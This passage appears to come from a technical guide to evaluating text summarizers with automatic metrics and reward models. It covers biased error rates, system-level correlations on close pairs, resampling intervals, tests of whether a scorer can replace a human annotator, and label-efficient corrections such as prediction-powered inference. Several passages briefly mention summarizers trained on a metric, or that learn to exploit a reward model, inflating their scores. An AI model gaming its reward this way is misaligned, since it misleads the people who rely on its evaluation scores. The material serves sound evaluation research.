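of the documents. For Metric 1, this is 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 48.5%, which correctly puts B ahead. For Metric 2, it is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 58.5%, which puts A well ahead. The agreement rates differ by a single point and give no hint of this.

Metric 1's errors shrink B's lead without reversing it. When the error rate e is the same in both directions, the win rate's distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, here from 5 points to 1.5. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 11 times as many documents. About 400 human labels would put a 45% win rate two standard errors below 50%, while Metric 1 would need about 4,400 documents to do the same. That is practical when scoring costs almost nothing. Scoring more documents with Metric 2 would make its estimate more precise, but the answer would still be wrong.

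Metric 2's pattern would arise if A wrote longer summaries and the metric overvalued length, or if A's developers had trained A on the metric. Uneven errors are also common with ROUGE. Of the answers Chaganty and colleagues collected, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, while only 1.3% were incorrect but scored above 0.5. A system that phrased correct answers in its own words would have received low scores for most of them.

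Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe human judgements as unbiased but variable, and metrics as biased but stable. In machine translation, they found that metrics identified the better system more reliably than people did when there were few human judgements or when the two systems were close in quality. The same happens in the example, where A would win the majority of only 51 labels about 24% of the time even though B is better. On 10,000 documents, Metric 1 would almost never rank A above B, but Metric 2 would do so every time.

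A team can tell the two metrics apart by calculating the error rate separately for A's wins and B's wins. With 400 labelled pairs, each rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap between 25% and 45% would be obvious.

Checking one automatic scorer against another is no substitute for checking it against human judgments. In Gehrmann's test of whether articles support their summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, far more often than two human annotators did. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that both models rely on similar features in the text.

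### Summarizers with similar scores

Published system-level correlations can also make a metric look better than it is because they include easy comparisons. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied two collections of human judgements on CNN/DM: SummEval, with 16 summarizers, and REALSumm, with 25. Some of these summarizers are much better than others, whereas a survey of recent papers found that new summarizers typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 100.

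The team therefore recalculated τ using only pairs of summarizers less than 0.5 points apart. ROUGE-1's correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0.0 on REALSumm. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.08 means that 54% of pairs are in the right order. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, did better, but its τ on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth of pairs.

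The size of the drop is uncertain because sixteen summarizers form only 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains 24, and the human scores come from just 100 documents. When two summarizers are nearly equal, the human ranking may itself be wrong, which would lower the correlation of even a perfect metric. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using future labels to compare similar summarizers directly. The result is also compatible with Wei and Jia's, since both metrics and small samples of human judgements are unreliable on close pairs.

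Their other proposal is to calculate the metric's averages from the full test set and the human averages from the judged documents, which requires no additional human judgments. Studies of metrics usually calculate both from the 100 or so documents that people have judged, but developers compare summarizers on the full test set, which for CNN/DM has 11,490 articles. Using the full set cut the variance of the metric's averages by about 99%. The confidence intervals for the system-level correlations became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human averages, since the rankings from two random samples of 100 documents had a τ of at most about 0.85 between them.

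The same analysis would suit reward models. A team that wants to act on a lead of 0.3 points should know how often people agreed with the metric when summarizers were about 0.3 points apart. A correlation that includes leads of 3 points doesn't measure this.

### Confidence intervals by resampling

A correlation calculated from 16 summarizers and 100 documents would have been different with other summarizers or other documents. Bootstrapping estimates how different. In the version that worked best in the 2021 study by Deutsch and colleagues, one step goes as follows:

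1. Draw M documents at random from the M available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw N summarizers from the N available in the same way.
3. Calculate the correlation from the drawn summarizers' scores on the drawn documents.

After 1,000 or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

Resampling only the documents gives a narrower interval, but it applies only to those particular summarizers. To see how much this matters, the team split SummEval's summarizers and documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other. The interval contained that correlation 70% of the time when the team resampled only documents, 81% when they resampled only summarizers, and 98% when they resampled both.

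The resulting intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the system-level τ could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could put between 9% and 54% of summarizer pairs in the wrong order. A reward model's reported system-level correlation of 0.6 is hard to interpret without such an interval.

Two metrics can have overlapping confidence intervals even when one is reliably better, because both depend on the same human scores. To compare a reward model with ROUGE, the study recommends a permutation test. The test first puts both metrics on the same scale. It then goes through the summaries, swapping the two metrics' scores for each one with probability one half, and recalculates the difference between the metrics' correlations with the human scores. If the metrics were equally good, swapping would make no systematic difference. The shuffle is repeated many times, and the p-value is the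 share of shuffles that produce a larger difference than the real one. In simulations, this test detected real differences far more often than bootstrapping did. Williams' test, which is standard in machine translation, hardly ever detected any. Among ten families of metrics, the permutation test showed that only BERTScore and QAEval, a metric based on question answering, improved on ROUGE with any consistency, and only in some settings.

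A team that only wants to know whether summarizer A beats summarizer B needs to resample only documents, because its claim is limited to those two summarizers. Each document's two summaries, scores and labels stay together in the resampling.

### Can a scorer stand in for a labeller?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a team may use the scorer in place of another human annotator. A correlation isn't enough to decide this, even with an interval. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have judged.

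The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it compares how well the scorer and the omitted annotator match the remaining annotators. Suppose that on 100 pairs of summaries, the scorer matches the others better on 16, the annotator does on 22, and the two tie on 62. The scorer is at least as good on 78% of the pairs, and the annotator on 84%. The annotator's lead is 6 points, with a standard error of about 6.

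Because a scorer is much cheaper than a human annotator, the test lets it be worse by up to a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The annotator's lead of 6 points is significantly below 20 points but not significantly below 10, so the scorer beats this annotator if the annotator is an expert but loses if the annotator is a crowdworker. The scorer passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

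On the expert ratings in SummEval, none of the six language models in the study beat any of the experts when given only instructions. With four rated examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini beat an average of 77% of the experts across repeated draws of 100 items, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%. When each quality was tested separately without examples, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

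On SummEval, Mistral's ratings were at least as close to the other experts' ratings as the omitted expert's were 62% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral's correlation with the experts was only 0.12, while GPT-4o's was 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. If most summaries get nearly full marks, a scorer that gives nearly full marks to everything will usually be close. A team should therefore check the correlation as well.

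The test needs the same annotators to judge all the items, which is rare in large labelling projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human judgements per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. The model passes if disagreement reliably rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

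Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a standard prompt, 35% of the combinations passed, and with the best prompt for each model, 47% did. On SummEval, agreement among the humans, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, while the two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.54 and 0.52, below the 0.56 that the margin allows. Omar and colleagues also checked the test itself on an image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine scorers that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, a scorer that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

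A reward model would be tested on which of two summaries it scores higher. Passing would mean that it predicts shared opinion about as well as one more labeller would. But neither test measures whether its errors favour a particular summarizer. Metric 1 and Metric 2 agree with people almost equally often, so they would probably both pass or both fail, even though only one of them ranks A and B correctly.

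### Subtracting the measured error

The team doesn't have to choose between human labels and the metric. It can score every document and ask people about a random sample, then use the sample to correct the metric. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply a classical technique called control variates to win rates. For each document, let z be 1 if a labeller prefers A, 0 if the labeller prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie. Let ẑ be the metric's prediction of z. For a reward model, ẑ is σ(r_A − r_B), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A's summary. The estimated win rate is

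mean of z on the sample − α × ( mean of ẑ on the sample − mean of ẑ on all documents )

The bracketed term measures how much more the sample happens to favor A than the full set does, according to the metric. The constant α sets how much of that difference to remove.

With α = 1, the terms rearrange into something simpler:

mean of ẑ on all documents − mean of (ẑ − z) on the sample

The corrected win rate is the metric's win rate minus its measured error. Suppose Metric 2 prefers A on 58.5% of 10,000 documents. In a random sample of 400, it prefers A on 59.5% and labellers prefer A on 46%. The measured error is 59.5 − 46 = 13.5 points, so the corrected win rate is 58.5 − 13.5 = 45%.

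For any fixed α the estimate is right on average, however bad the metric, because the two means of ẑ have the same expected value. A poor metric therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the team scores far more documents than it labels, the variance per label is close to

Var(z) − 2α Cov(z, ẑ) + α² Var(ẑ)

This is smallest at α = Cov(z, ẑ) / Var(ẑ). Substituting that value gives

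(1 − ρ²) × Var(z)

where ρ is the correlation between z and ẑ. The same precision then requires a fraction ρ² fewer labels. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the labels, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. In practice the team has to estimate α from the labelled sample, which introduces a bias that Zhou and colleagues found negligible.

For Metric 2, the correlation is 0.30 and the best α is 0.31, which gives 46 − 0.31 × 1 = 45.7% in the example and saves about 9% of the labels. Subtracting the full error (α = 1) would be worse than ignoring the metric, because the variance per label would be 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the labels alone. Metric 1 also saves about 9%, so the two metrics are equally useful once the labels have removed Metric 2's bias.

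### How many labels the metric saves

The method has mostly produced small reductions in the number of human judgements needed. Chaganty and colleagues tested it in 2018 on summarizers and question-answering systems, using ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity. The reduction was 7% to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance, so a better statistical method alone would not have helped much.

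Noise in the labels also limits the savings. If ρ_f is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of unlimited readers, instead of with one label, then the number of labels falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ_f² + γ)

With γ = 1, even a perfect metric only halves the number of human judgments needed. Changing the annotators' task can lower γ. When Chaganty and colleagues had workers correct each summary instead of rating it, and measured how much the workers changed, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing a summary needs is an imperfect measure of its quality.

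Reward models should do better than the metrics of 2018, though not dramatically. When the win rate is near 50% and the metric only picks a winner, ρ is about 2 × agreement − 1. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model reached 70.8% agreement on TL;DR, which gives a ρ of 0.42 and would save 17% of the labels. With 400 labels, the standard error of the win rate would fall from 2.5 to 2.3 points. Saving half of the labels would take about 85% agreement, which is probably more than a metric can reach against single labellers' choices on that dataset.

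Zhou and colleagues' results for chat models are in the same range. They tested scorers ranging from a 2-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4. The scorers reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2% without fine-tuning, and by up to 24.8% after fine-tuning on existing human judgements of other chat models. A team can estimate its own saving in advance by labelling a small sample and squaring the correlation between the scores and the human labels.

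A reward model will probably reduce the need for human labels less when the team is estimating a summarizer's average rating than when it is estimating a win rate. The model's scores include an unknown constant for each document, which cancels when two summaries of the same document are compared. It doesn't cancel in an average rating, so it adds variation unrelated to the human ratings unless the team subtracts the reference summary's score.

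### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a more general form of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which works for many statistics besides averages. For an average, the basic version is the estimator with α = 1. A 2024 refinement, PPI++, adds an adjustable weight that corresponds to α.

Several recent papers apply it to language models that act as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out the variance of the basic version for yes-or-no judgements. The part that depends on the labels comes to

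( disagreement rate − bias² ) / number of labels

where the bias is the difference between the judge's average and the true one. For Metric 2, the numerator is 0.36 − 0.135² = 0.34, as before. Labels alone have a numerator of at most 0.25. For a win rate near 50% and a judge with little bias, the basic version therefore helps only if the judge agrees with people more than about 75% of the time. Many reward models don't, so they need the adjustable weight.

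*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the evaluation score is for a whole query. The paper tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. Evaluations of summaries can have the same mismatch, for example when people check individual sentences for accuracy but the team wants a figure for whole summaries.

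### Labels from the summarizers under test

All these corrections depend on a labelled sample that shows how the metric behaves on the summaries being evaluated. Labels from an earlier evaluation may not show this, because a metric's errors can change from one summarizer to the next. In Chaganty and colleagues' data, the correlation between metrics and human judgement varied considerably between systems, and word-overlap metrics did better on systems that copied more. They also report that metrics trained on human judgements generalized poorly to systems outside their training data.

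Suppose a team has old labels comparing two other summarizers. People were evenly split between them, and Metric 2 was wrong 35% of the time in each direction. These errors cancel out, so the measured error in the win rate is 0. Subtracting it leaves A's win rate at 58.5%, but the true rate is 45%.

A different kind of correction does even worse. Instead of subtracting an average error, one can estimate the two error rates a and b and solve the formula for the metric's figure, here called q, to recover the true win rate:

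p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

With the correct rates of 25% and 45%, this gives (0.585 − 0.45)/0.30 = 45%. With the old rates of 35% and 35%, it gives 78%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a corrected estimate can remain unbiased when the labelled data and the test data differ, under what it calls a mild and realistic assumption about the judge. For a correction based on error rates, the rates have to be the same in both datasets. That is plausible if only the proportion of good answers changes. It is much less plausible when the new data come from a summarizer that writes differently, and least plausible when its developers trained it on the judge.

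The labels should therefore come from a random sample of the comparisons the team wants to report. If the team picks the cases in which the reward model is most confident, or those with the lowest scores, the measured error won't apply to the rest. Each new summarizer needs its own labels, which is the method's main drawback.

With such labels, the correction works even for a summarizer that has learned to exploit the reward model, because the inflated scores appear in the sample and the estimator removes the inflation. However, the reward model then saves less labelling. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers on 62.3% of pairs of summaries from the summarizer trained on human feedback. If that rate held for comparisons with another summarizer, and the win rate were near 50%, the reward model would save about 6% of the labelling.

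The corrected figure estimates what these labellers would have said about every document, so it keeps any mistakes they share. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgements are an unreliable gold standard because annotators are biased, and that LLM judges fine-tuned on those judgements acquire the same biases. If the labellers reward copying, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, the corrected figure will also favour copied summaries.
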